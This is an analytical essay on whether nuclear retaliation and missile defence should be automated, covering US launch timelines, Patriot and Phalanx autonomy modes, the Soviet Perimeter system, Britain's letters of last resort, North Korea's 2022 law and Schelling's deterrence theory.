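# Automated nuclear retaliation and missile defence: the case for and against acting without a human in the loop

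## Retaliation, interception and the points where a person can decide

A state under missile attack can fire interceptors at the incoming missiles (missile defence) or nuclear weapons at the attacker (retaliation). Either response may have to come within minutes, and militaries have automated some of the steps between warning and firing. This is routine in missile defence. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz said that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Automation is rare and much disputed in nuclear retaliation, though the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for use if its leaders could no longer give orders.

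### First strike, second strike and decapitation

*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines nuclear deterrence as preventing an attack by making sure that any aggressor would face unacceptable consequences in return. Deterrence works only if the opponent believes that enough weapons, and someone able to order their use, would survive its attack. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack.

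The United States spreads its nuclear weapons over intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in fixed silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. The silos are much more vulnerable than submarines on patrol because an opponent knows where they are. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, judged the submarines highly survivable. It concluded that a large part of the American force would almost certainly survive a Russian attack. The United States could therefore ride out an attack, meaning that it could wait until warheads had landed before deciding whether to retaliate, and still have many weapons left.

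Instead of attacking the weapons, an attacker might attempt a decapitation strike, which aims to kill the leaders or cut the communications needed to order retaliation. Such a strike targets the state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that carry warnings and orders to and from the nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space for the American version. Cortino and Murphy describe two conflicting demands on it: the weapons must always fire when the president orders it, even after an attack, and they must never fire by accident or without that order. Much of the argument over automatic retaliation is about this conflict, since a machine that could act after the president's death would serve the first demand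 at the expense of the second.

Exposed silos and fragile command links also weaken crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. A government that expects to lose its missiles or its leaders has a reason to fire early, and an opponent who knows this has a reason to fire even earlier.

### From warning to launch

A missile launched from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes almost minute by minute what would happen in those 30 minutes.

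Satellites automatically detect the heat of the rocket engines within about a minute of launch, during the boost phase, when the engines are burning (the first four to seven minutes of flight for these missiles). They send the data at once to several warning centres, including those of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces.

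People assess the warning, with help from computers. By minute four, the warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. Chambers and colleagues explain that analysts weigh the international situation as well as the signal, and that a threat counts as viable only when two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles both detect it. The military calls this rule dual phenomenology, and in practice the sensors are infrared satellites and ground radars. On Blair's timeline, however, the president gets the call between minutes four and nine, if confidence is medium or high, and the radars detect the missiles only between minutes ten and fifteen. The first conversation would therefore rest on the satellites and whatever intelligence is available. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, adds that a president under this pressure might order a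 launch before the ground systems could supply more information.

The president alone makes the decision. The head of Strategic Command takes about a minute to describe the threat and the possible responses, most of which planners prepared long before. The president then has from minute ten to minute seventeen to listen, think and consult whichever advisers have managed to join the call. The president can choose to wait for the warheads to land. If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon's command centre takes half a minute to check, by asking for a code, that the order comes from the president.

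The command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of roughly 150 characters and sends it straight to the crews, who check its codes against those in their safes. A squadron of 50 ICBMs has five launch crews of two officers each, and Knight-Boyle notes that the missiles launch if two crews turn their keys, even if the other six officers refuse. On Blair's timeline the ICBMs leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. American submarines start firing at about minute 35. Nobody can recall or disarm any of these missiles in flight.

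That leaves the president seven minutes to decide. Other estimates are similar. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts allow less than ten minutes, and Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six. A missile from a nearby submarine would arrive in fifteen minutes. On Blair's timeline, the steps before the president's deliberation take about ten minutes and those after it about five, so unless these steps went faster, the president would have no time to deliberate before impact.

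All these figures describe one scenario, and Chambers and colleagues object to treating it as the normal case. They point out that a president can take as long as he or she likes to decide, unless he or she wants to launch the ICBMs before the warheads arrive or fears losing the power to give orders. They regard an attack large enough to create that pressure as extremely unlikely. Both accounts can be right, because Blair's timeline applies to launch on warning, which means launching in response to sensor reports before any warhead has landed. Whether the United States should keep that option is a separate dispute.

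### From radar to interceptor

Interception passes through the same steps in far less time. Patriot, the US Army's land-based system against aircraft and missiles, is the best-documented example, largely thanks to John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on it for some 35 years. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the steps of an engagement. The radar detects an object and classifies it. The crew and the computer work out whether it is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow them to shoot at it. Either the crew or the computer then decides to fire. The missile steers itself to the target, and the operator can still abort it in flight, which nobody can do with an ICBM.

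A missile travelling one kilometre a second and first detected 60 kilometres away arrives in a minute, which must cover identification, the decision and the interceptor's flight. A rocket travelling 300 metres a second, fired at a tank from 300 metres away, hits in one second. Hawley considers the process of intercepting ballistic missiles too complex and too brief for direct human participation. The general who asked for an inquiry into Patriot's errors in the 2003 Iraq war described the crews' day as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic".

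Ships have even less room for a human decision. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships keep as their last defence against missiles, searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them (U.S. Navy, *MK 15*, 2021). It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so it can shoot for about 21 seconds before somebody has to reload it.

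### Approving a shot and switching on a system

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, classify weapons by how much control a person has over their firing. With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot fire until a person approves that particular action. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it fires by itself and nobody can intervene in time. They counted at least 30 countries with defences that had on-the-loop modes, for attacks that leave a person too little time to respond.

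These labels are clear only when applied to a specific task. Scharre's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* lists the tasks that make up an engagement, including finding a target, tracking it, identifying it, ranking it against others, aiming, timing the shot and homing in. A machine may do any one of these while people do the rest. According to a U.S. Army field manual, Patriot's computer can run the engagement automatically or semi-automatically, and a separate setting makes identification automatic or manual. A crew could let the computer identify a radar contact and still decide for itself whether to fire. The American nuclear chain is also partly automated. Satellites raise the alarm and computers predict where the warheads will fall, but no missile is launched without a president's order.

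A human in the loop may therefore know little. Scharre's example is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot chooses the target, so a human is in the loop, but the pilot bases that choice on radar data that a computer has already interpreted.

The modes also differ in when the person decides. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, a person switches the system on, and it then selects and fires at targets that meet preset criteria unless an operator halts it. A person decides in both cases, but the operator who approves a shot judges one object on the evidence available at that moment, while the commander who turns on automatic mode judges a whole class of objects in advance and relies on the criteria to sort them correctly. American policy on autonomous weapons allows the second kind of decision. The Congressional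 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated" can select and engage targets without further intervention. In a separate note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the human judgment the policy requires may consist of assessing the setting and deciding to deploy the weapon. An official who promises that a human will always decide may therefore mean either kind of decision.

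Confusing an order to prepare with an order to fire can kill people. In the 2003 war, after a Patriot unit had shot down a British Tornado by mistake, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody readied them. In Hawley's account, radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, wanting only to be prepared. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, readying the launchers was the last condition for firing. The first available launcher fired, and its interceptor destroyed a US Navy F-18.

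A person on the loop offers some protection, but less than the term suggests. Scharre points out that operators may learn of a malfunction only after the system has hit the wrong target. They can then shut it down, which limits the number of mistakes but doesn't prevent the first.

The same distinction applies to retaliation. A president who picks a strike option during an attack approves a shot. In an article on the site of Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggest that a president could tell a machine in advance which response to give to which attack. That president would be switching on a system. Predelegation, which means giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, lies somewhere between the two. The leader still decides before the attack, but a subordinate has to judge whether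 the conditions hold.

### What each mistake costs

Chambers and colleagues note that a president might retaliate on a false warning, or might fail to act in time when acting would have helped. James Acton, in a 2019 piece for the Carnegie Endowment, identifies the same two dangers and attributes both to time pressure. Interception carries versions of both dangers.

A mistaken retaliation could do far more harm than a mistaken interception. A mistaken interceptor may kill an aircraft's crew of two or, at worst, a few hundred airline passengers. A mistaken retaliation could put hundreds of warheads on a country that had not attacked, and that country would probably answer with its own. Failing to intercept can also kill the people under the missile. After the Patriot errors of 2003, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley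 notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. The rule did no harm only because Iraq had no more missiles to fire.

The harm from failing to retaliate is much harder to state. Unlike an interceptor, retaliation does not protect people from warheads already in flight. Its value lies mostly in deterring an attack beforehand and partly, as Chambers and colleagues argue, in destroying weapons that the attacker has yet to use. If a president does not launch within 30 minutes, submarines can still launch later, provided that somebody survives to give the order.

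Let p be the probability that the attack is real, M the harm from firing by mistake, and F the harm from holding fire when the attack is real. As a rule of thumb, firing is better when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × M, or equivalently when p exceeds M / (M + F). The following examples use invented numbers and count only lives. If a ship with a crew of 200 faces an unknown aircraft that may be a friendly fighter with two people aboard, the threshold is 2/202, about 1 per cent, so the ship should shoot on slight evidence. If the aircraft may be an airliner with 300 aboard, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. If a mistaken retaliation would kill 100 million people and holding fire against a real attack would do harm equivalent to one million deaths, the president should be 99 per cent sure before launching. If holding fire would do as much harm as the mistake, the threshold would be 50 per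 cent.

For interception, the answer depends mainly on what else might be in the sky. For retaliation, it depends on F, which nobody can measure. Someone who trusts the submarines and their communications to survive will think F is small and want near certainty before a launch, which sensors alone can hardly provide. Someone who expects a decapitation strike to succeed will think F is very large and find automatic launch much easier to justify.

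## Perimeter and other systems built to retaliate after the leadership is dead

A government that fears a decapitation strike can launch early, on sensor reports alone, or it can arrange for retaliation to follow even if no leader survives to order it. Soviet planners worked on the second option from the 1970s. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, traces their choice to a dispute among missile design bureaus in the late 1960s, which a high-level commission settled by recommending that the Soviet Union ride out an attack and then retaliate. Planners considered launch on warning but rejected it because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the silos, and Soviet radars would have detected the warheads too late for the leaders to decide.

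A country that rides out a nuclear attack can retaliate only if someone can still give the order and the order can still reach the missiles. Perimeter, which Western writers usually call the Dead Hand, was part of the Soviet answer to both problems. Engineers began work on it in 1974 and it entered service in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student paper that draws on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009).

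Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, argues that Perimeter and the Dead Hand are different things. In the strict sense, Perimeter is a communication system that uses rockets to send out launch orders. The Dead Hand is the wider scheme by which somebody, or something, other than the leaders could issue the order. Much of the disagreement about how automatic the system was comes from confusing the two.

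### From the leaders' command to the command rockets

In peacetime, the Soviet launch system could not physically carry out a launch order until the leaders sent a preliminary command to connect it. Podvig believes that sending this command took a conference call between the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and that the general secretary, unlike an American president, almost certainly could not act alone. The command launched nothing, so the leaders could send it on fairly weak evidence, either after an early-warning alarm or before any alarm if a crisis looked bad enough.

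The preliminary command also gave at least one reserve command post permission to launch under certain conditions. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited, lists three. The supreme commander had to have authorised this kind of strike in advance, the equipment had to confirm that it had lost contact with him, and detectors had to have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory. The sensors measured ground shocks, light, radiation and air pressure, so a single faulty instrument would not have been enough to meet the third condition. Podvig's 2025 paper adds that the reserve post also had to establish the loss of the General Staff's central command post. The decision therefore stayed with the leaders as long as they could be reached.

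If all the conditions held, authority passed to the reserve post. In Hoffman's account, as Beudot summarises it, three duty officers in a buried spherical bunker then decided whether to fire the command rockets. In flight, these rockets would broadcast the launch order and unlocking codes by radio over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, and surviving silo missiles would launch without any action by their own crews. Later versions could also transmit to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

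One reason the designers bypassed the crews was that, during exercises, many officers who received a launch order had tried to call headquarters to confirm it. Beudot counts this as a source of confusion that Perimeter removed, which is true if the order is genuine, but the calls were also a check against false orders. The Soviet Union had 1,398 land-based ICBM launchers in 1985, and under Perimeter only the handful of people in the bunker could hesitate over launching them.

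### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, identified the launches as a test of Perimeter. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had corroborated key details.

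From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent an activating message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that normally keep lower ranks from launching. The station sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. An SS-18, one of the largest Soviet ICBMs, then launched from its silo and flew to the test range in Kamchatka.

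This is good evidence that the radio chain worked from end to end, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the system. Nobody could test the sensors against a real nuclear attack, and the exercise could not show what officers would do if they believed Moscow had been destroyed. These are the parts that the later accounts disagree about.

### How much of it was automatic

According to Blair's 1993 article, the activated station detects a break in communications and nuclear explosions nearby, forms the launch order itself and transmits it, and the rockets "automatically fire themselves". Only a small team needs to be present, to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and everything else is "totally automated".

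Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces who helped to build Perimeter, called the officers who operated it a "last layer of sanity". He thought that they might refuse to launch even during a nuclear attack, since there would be little point if half the globe had already gone. Hoffman and the journalist Nicholas Thompson both relied on him in 2009. Hoffman was less hopeful, and suspected that a well-drilled crew would push the button once its short checklist was complete. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), Thompson reported that the system worked in four steps (switching on, sensing, trying to reach the leaders, concluding that it was time to retaliate) and did not describe it as totally automatic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarised it as putting the power to retaliate in the hands of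 a single man in a bunker with a button.

Blair and Yarynich agreed that people were present but disagreed about whether those people had a decision to make. A retired officer's memory of what his colleagues would have done can't settle that question.

There is better evidence that the Soviet Union had not removed the people altogether by 1985. That year, when Perimeter entered service, Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained in an internal document that nobody was paying enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" that the top leaders would activate in a crisis. Podvig's website published the document in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). An official in Belyakov's position is unlikely to have asked for a system the country already had.

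The 2001 chapter describes the original plan that engineers considered for Perimeter. The leader could activate the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch by themselves if no order to stop arrived within a set time. He could cancel after a false alarm, but if he died, there would be no order to stop and the missiles would launch. The planners rejected this version because they feared the process might be impossible to stop. The chapter concludes that the deployed system would launch the rockets only on a human order.

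Whether Perimeter could be fully automatic is still disputed. Smith (2009), a historian of superweapons, reports in the short piece *The Dead Hand* that declassified interviews with former Soviet officials raise the possibility of full automation, though some of the same officials doubted that the system was ever fully deployed. Podvig's account has also changed a little. In 2006 he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. In 2026 he wrote that the wider scheme could in principle run automatically, and that the Soviet Union had this capability in the 1980s but did not use it. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the rockets and the second about the command post that orders their launch.

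The Soviet Union most likely considered a fully automatic system but decided against it, and built one that left its last human operators very little to do. Its leaders would have switched the system on in advance, and a few officers would still have had to approve the launch.

Podvig doubts that it matters much whether an operator turns a key when a red light comes on or a wire carries the signal from the light to the key. One incident suggests that the operator can make a difference. The Rocket Forces command centre once sent out a preliminary command by mistake. The rules required every missile division to raise its readiness, but only one did so, because the others recognised the error. However, this happened in peacetime, when nothing had exploded and headquarters could still answer the telephone. After real explosions and silence from Moscow, officers in the bunker would have far less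 reason to suspect a mistake, and they would probably launch.

### What is known of it today

The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed its existence in 2011, according to Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”*. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded Donald Trump during a public quarrel of how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, and Trump ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's remark shows that Russian politicians find the system useful as a threat, but it contains no information about how the system works.

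More details came out in September 2026 in Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), produced with the Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group in exile. It draws on some two million Russian procurement documents, which show that from 2018 to 2024 the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for Object 1335, a command bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky in the Urals. Vladimir Putin had told military leaders in 2020 that an "absolutely secure" facility for controlling the nuclear forces was nearly complete (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Bunker nucléaire de Poutine*, 2026).

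Documents about steel and cable cannot show what the bunker does, so the investigators relied on publications by Russian officers, which The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who took part in the upgrade, wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation at the site on experimental combat duty. A colonel named Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023, after years of trials. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

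The investigators concluded that Russia had revived the Dead Hand. Podvig, whom they interviewed, disagrees, saying it was never switched off. He points to a poster, found by the Dossier Center, with a chronology of the military unit that runs the bunker. Construction began in 1982, and he reads the chronology as showing that the site has been operating for some time. The bunker is also only one of several reserve command posts, some of them airborne. He accepts that Russia has completed a significant upgrade, but sees no sign that it has changed the principles of command.

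Podvig has the stronger argument about the word "reactivated", but Khalin's statement is harder to dismiss. Khalin says the upgraded post can work in both an "automated" mode, with an operator, and an "automatic" mode, without one. Podvig replies that the option is old, which is probably true. But the evidence that the Soviet leadership declined to use the automatic mode dates from the 1980s, and no comparable document shows what today's leaders have decided. The safest conclusion is that Russia has a working system that can run without people, and that nobody outside the Russian command knows whether it would be used that way.

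### Does guaranteed retaliation let leaders wait?

Perimeter's designers argued that it made nuclear war less likely, although it appears to do the opposite. According to The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, Yarynich described it as insurance against hasty decisions by leaders acting on unverified information. A leader who sees an alarm and believes he will be dead in ten minutes has to decide at once whether to launch. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed, he can send the preliminary command, which launches nothing, and wait. If the alarm is false, no warheads land and no missiles are launched in response.

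Gennady Khromov, who worked for the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s, described the Soviet launch procedure in notes that appear on Podvig's site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). The leaders were to use the minutes between the alarm and the first impact to decide and prepare, but they could order the launch only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. They could even choose to treat a single explosion as an accident and absorb it. Such a rule protects a state from false alarms better than any improvement in sensors could, because the launch depends on the one signal that is almost impossible to fake.

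The argument depends on q, the leader's confidence that retaliation will still happen if he waits. The threshold from the previous section, M / (M + F), shows how. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mistaken launch (M) would cause 100 million deaths and that never retaliating would be equally bad. Then F, the harm from holding fire, is (1 − q) × 100 million, and the threshold is 1 / (2 − q). If he has no confidence in the system, the leader should launch when he is 50 per cent sure that an attack is real. He needs to be 67 per cent sure at q = 0.5, about 91 per cent at q = 0.9, and 99 per cent at q = 0.99, so at that level of confidence he should almost always wait.

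That formula doesn't depend on what the enemy knows, so the system would have calmed Soviet leaders even if it had been completely secret. But secrecy undermines deterrence, because an American planner who had never heard of Perimeter could still have believed that a decapitation strike would work. Ron Rosenbaum, borrowing from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, argued in Slate that a secret doomsday machine is useless as a deterrent. Belyakov evidently recognised the problem too, because his 1985 proposal included, in brackets, a notification to the adversary. Whether an automatic threat that the enemy knows about deters better than a human one is a separate question.

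Secrecy also did nothing to reduce American haste. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to tell the United States that it planned to wait, and that American analysts saw its missile programme of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability, which gave the United States a reason to keep its own forces ready to launch quickly. Telling the Americans might not have helped, since they treated the Soviet pledge of 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first with considerable scepticism.

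Distrust is a more serious problem for the designers' argument, because q is a leader's belief. The interviews Smith mentions show that some Soviet officials doubted the system's reliability. A general secretary who shared those doubts and put q at a half would have been back near the threshold for launching on a decent alarm, however reliable the system actually was. He could not have checked, because a full test needs a nuclear war. According to Hoffman, Leonid Brezhnev was terrified of having to make the decision, so he may well have welcomed any system that relieved him of it. But there is no record of a Soviet leader holding back during an alarm because he trusted Perimeter, and the case for its calming effect remains an argument about what a rational leader would do.

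Perimeter deserves only a small part of the credit for letting Soviet leaders wait rather than launch on warning. Beudot writes that Soviet policy before Perimeter was to launch on warning, which would mean that Perimeter changed a great deal. Khromov, who was much closer to the decisions, denied that the Soviet Union had ever relied on launch on warning, and he corrected the 2001 book on this point because it had used American terms that did not fit Soviet practice. On his account, more than a decade before Perimeter entered service, the leaders had already chosen to wait. Hardened silos, many channels of communication (of which Perimeter became one) and modest requirements for retaliation made waiting tolerable. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these would still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

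*Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) argues that the United States should give up launch on warning and build a command system that could survive an attack and order a second strike. The Soviet designers of Perimeter reasoned the same way, but Blair's system would rely on living successors instead of sensors.

A country with a guaranteed second strike can still choose to launch before an attack lands. Russia's published nuclear doctrine of 2020 reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched against it, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may serve mainly to keep an attacker uncertain, because the geography that made launch on warning risky for the Soviet Union has not changed. Still, Russia wrote launch on warning into its doctrine while it was spending heavily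 on the bunker in the Urals.

### How the United States and Britain solved the same problem

If an attack kills a country's leaders, someone still has to decide whether to retaliate, and the order has to reach the weapons. The United States left the decision to people and used rockets and aircraft to transmit the order.

President Eisenhower approved instructions in the late 1950s that allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him. In a 1993 article, Blair called this the American version of the doomsday machine, "with less technical gadgetry". The conditions were lost contact with the national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which were close to Perimeter's. He found that such arrangements lasted until at least the mid-1980s and presumed they were still in force when he wrote. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force also kept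 a command aircraft with a general aboard in the air at all times, so that one attack could not kill everybody able to give an order.

With predelegation, a senior officer can notice something that no checklist foresaw. But unlike a bunker with three officers, predelegation spreads the power to start a nuclear war among more people, during a crisis, based on instructions written in calmer times. The opponent may worry about this too. According to Beudot, one of the uncertainties that made Perimeter attractive to Soviet leaders was the fear that an American submarine captain might launch on his own authority.

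The United States had a similar system to the Soviet command rockets for transmitting launch orders. From the 1960s until 1991, the Emergency Rocket Communications System kept a few Minuteman missiles fitted with radio transmitters instead of warheads. A crew would have recorded a launch message and fired the missile, which would then have broadcast the message from space to bombers, submarines and silo crews over a vast area. American crews who received the order would still have had to turn their keys, whereas a Soviet command rocket would have launched the silo missiles directly.

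The Airborne Launch Control System comes closer to that. If an attack destroys the underground launch centres, officers in an aircraft can launch the Minuteman missiles by radio. The Air Force tested it again in 2026. Like Perimeter, the system bypasses the silo crews, but the officers aboard the aircraft need a valid order to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American "dead hand" would let a machine supply that order.

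Britain always has a submarine on patrol that an attacker is very unlikely to find, so it needs neither sensors nor command rockets. On taking office, each prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the four missile submarines, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter is kept in a safe on board. A commander who has lost contact with Britain opens it only after a series of checks, one of which is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The options are said to include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

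With Britain's letters of last resort, as with Perimeter, a leader decides in advance and dies before anyone acts on the decision. But the submarine can wait for days, long enough for its crew to find out if they were wrong to think Britain had been destroyed. The letter may also order them not to fire, an order that activating a dead hand cannot give. An enemy cannot know which order the letter contains, so a prime minister can threaten retaliation in public and forbid it in private. This makes the threat slightly less certain, but it also means that someone may have considered whether killing millions more people would serve any purpose once deterrence had failed.

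### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea's parliament wrote automatic nuclear retaliation into law in September 2022. Under the law, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control of the country's nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the weapons, so his death is the obvious weak point. The clause appears to be a response to South Korea's openly declared plan to strike the North's leadership with conventional missiles if a nuclear attack seems imminent.

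North Korea's trigger is much looser than Perimeter's. The Soviet scheme required both nuclear explosions on national territory and silence from the leaders. The North Korean law requires only that an attack has endangered the command system, and elsewhere it allows nuclear use when an attack on the leadership, nuclear or not, has begun or seems imminent. A conventional missile strike on a headquarters might be enough, and so might a false belief that one was coming.

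North Korea's law does not define "automatically". The word could equally well describe a machine or officers acting on sealed orders, and no public evidence shows that the country has the sensor network a machine would need. The clause may therefore amount to predelegation. In 2023 parliament also wrote the country's nuclear policy into the constitution, which made the policy harder to retract but did not change what "automatically" would mean in practice.

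The designers' argument for Perimeter applies poorly to North Korea. Kim could in principle wait out a doubtful alarm, knowing that his officers would retaliate if he were killed. But North Korea's rule treats danger to the command as sufficient cause for a launch, which shifts the pressure to act quickly from Kim to his subordinates. They would have to judge within minutes, perhaps without working telephones, whether the danger was real. North Korea has published this rule, which is less cautious than the trigger the Soviet Union built and kept secret. Publishing it may well deter a decapitation strike, but the looser trigger leaves much more room for a nuclear war that nobody in Pyongyang had decided to start.

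## Whether an automatic threat deters better

North Korea published its rule of automatic retaliation, presumably so that its enemies would know about it. A government that announces such a rule hopes its enemies will take the threat more seriously if no human has to choose to carry it out. Theorists have argued since the 1950s about whether this works, and there is now some experimental evidence.

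### Why an attacker might doubt that retaliation would come

Suppose that a nuclear attack has destroyed a country's main cities, and that a surviving leader still has missiles on submarines. Firing them would kill millions of people in the attacking country and would not bring back the dead at home. It might also provoke the attacker to use its remaining weapons. The threat existed mainly to prevent the attack, and it has already failed. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, describes the purpose of such a threat as "deterrence ex ante, not revenge ex post". The threat has a credibility problem because an attacker who follows the same reasoning may conclude that a sensible leader would not retaliate.

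How much the problem matters depends on how likely retaliation has to be to deter an attack. Let G be what the attacker gains if no retaliation follows, L what it loses if retaliation does follow, and r the chance of retaliation. The attacker's expected gain is (1 − r) × G and its expected loss is r × L, so the gain exceeds the loss only while r is below G / (G + L). If G is 1 and L is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. (These numbers, like all those in the worked examples below, are invented for illustration.) Schelling derived the same condition with the gain set at 1 and the loss at X, which makes the threshold 1 / (1 + X).

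On these figures the credibility problem looks small. An attacker who sees even a one-in-ten chance of retaliation should not attack, and few people would think an American or Russian leader that unlikely to retaliate. A machine that raised r from 50 to 95 per cent would not change this attacker's decision.

An automatic threat could make a difference if G were large compared with L, the loss from retaliation. G is the gain from attacking compared with not attacking, so a government that expects an attack at any moment may see much to gain from striking first. If G equals L, it will attack unless it thinks retaliation is at least 50 per cent likely. An attacker who expects its first strike to destroy most of the victim's weapons will also put L much lower, and if L is only twice G, the threshold is 33 per cent. A decapitation strike instead lowers r, the likelihood of retaliation. The case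 for an automatic system is therefore strongest in a severe crisis against an enemy who believes it can kill the leadership, and much weaker against one who already fears a modest chance of losing its cities.

### Schelling on binding oneself

Schelling's basic remedy for a threat that nobody believes is to make it true. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will not go above $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet, he has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by giving up the option of paying more.

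People can give up options in several ways. A driver can go too fast to stop in time. A government can pass the decision to someone who will want to carry out the threat, as in Schelling's example of giving sadists the authority to punish. It can also make backing down so humiliating that even a ruinous fight looks better. An automatic launch system resembles the speeding car, while predelegation passes the decision to someone who may or may not be more eager than the government to carry out the threat.

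A leader can also promise an automatic response without building an automated system. In his address of 22 October 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. Schelling's later book, *Arms and Influence*, calls this a declaration on "automaticity" (quoted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*). The speech put Kennedy's reputation at stake, but he would still have had to give the order to retaliate, a step that an automated system would remove.

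### The threat that leaves something to chance

Some threats are too large to believe. Few Soviet leaders would have expected the United States to start a nuclear war deliberately over a minor act of aggression. But Schelling noticed that a country can credibly threaten to create a risk of war, even if it would never choose war. In his example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't want to crash, but the hitchhiker has good reason to obey because the car may crash anyway.

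Schelling thought that nuclear forces already had some of the effect of an automatic threat, because they posed what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". When tension rises, both sides put their forces on alert, and false alarms and panicky decisions become more dangerous. A government that knows this has a reason to avoid provoking a crisis, even if it is sure that its opponent would never calmly decide to launch.

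Schelling's mathematics weighs against automatic retaliation. He assumed that the risk of a threat going off by accident rises in proportion to the certainty that the threatener will carry it out. For example, a driver who speeds up to frighten a hitchhiker may crash before the hitchhiker has had time to obey, and a dog that bites trespassers may also bite the postman.

Let t be the probability that the threatener acts if the enemy defies it, and a × t the probability that the threat goes off even though the enemy has complied. The threatener gains 1 if the enemy complies and nothing goes wrong, and loses Y in an accident. Making the threat is worthwhile only if (1 − at) − atY > 0, so t must be below 1 / (a(1 + Y)). It must also be above 1 / (1 + X), or the enemy will not be deterred. Between these limits, raising t increases the risk of an accident without adding deterrence, so the best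 t is just above the lower limit.

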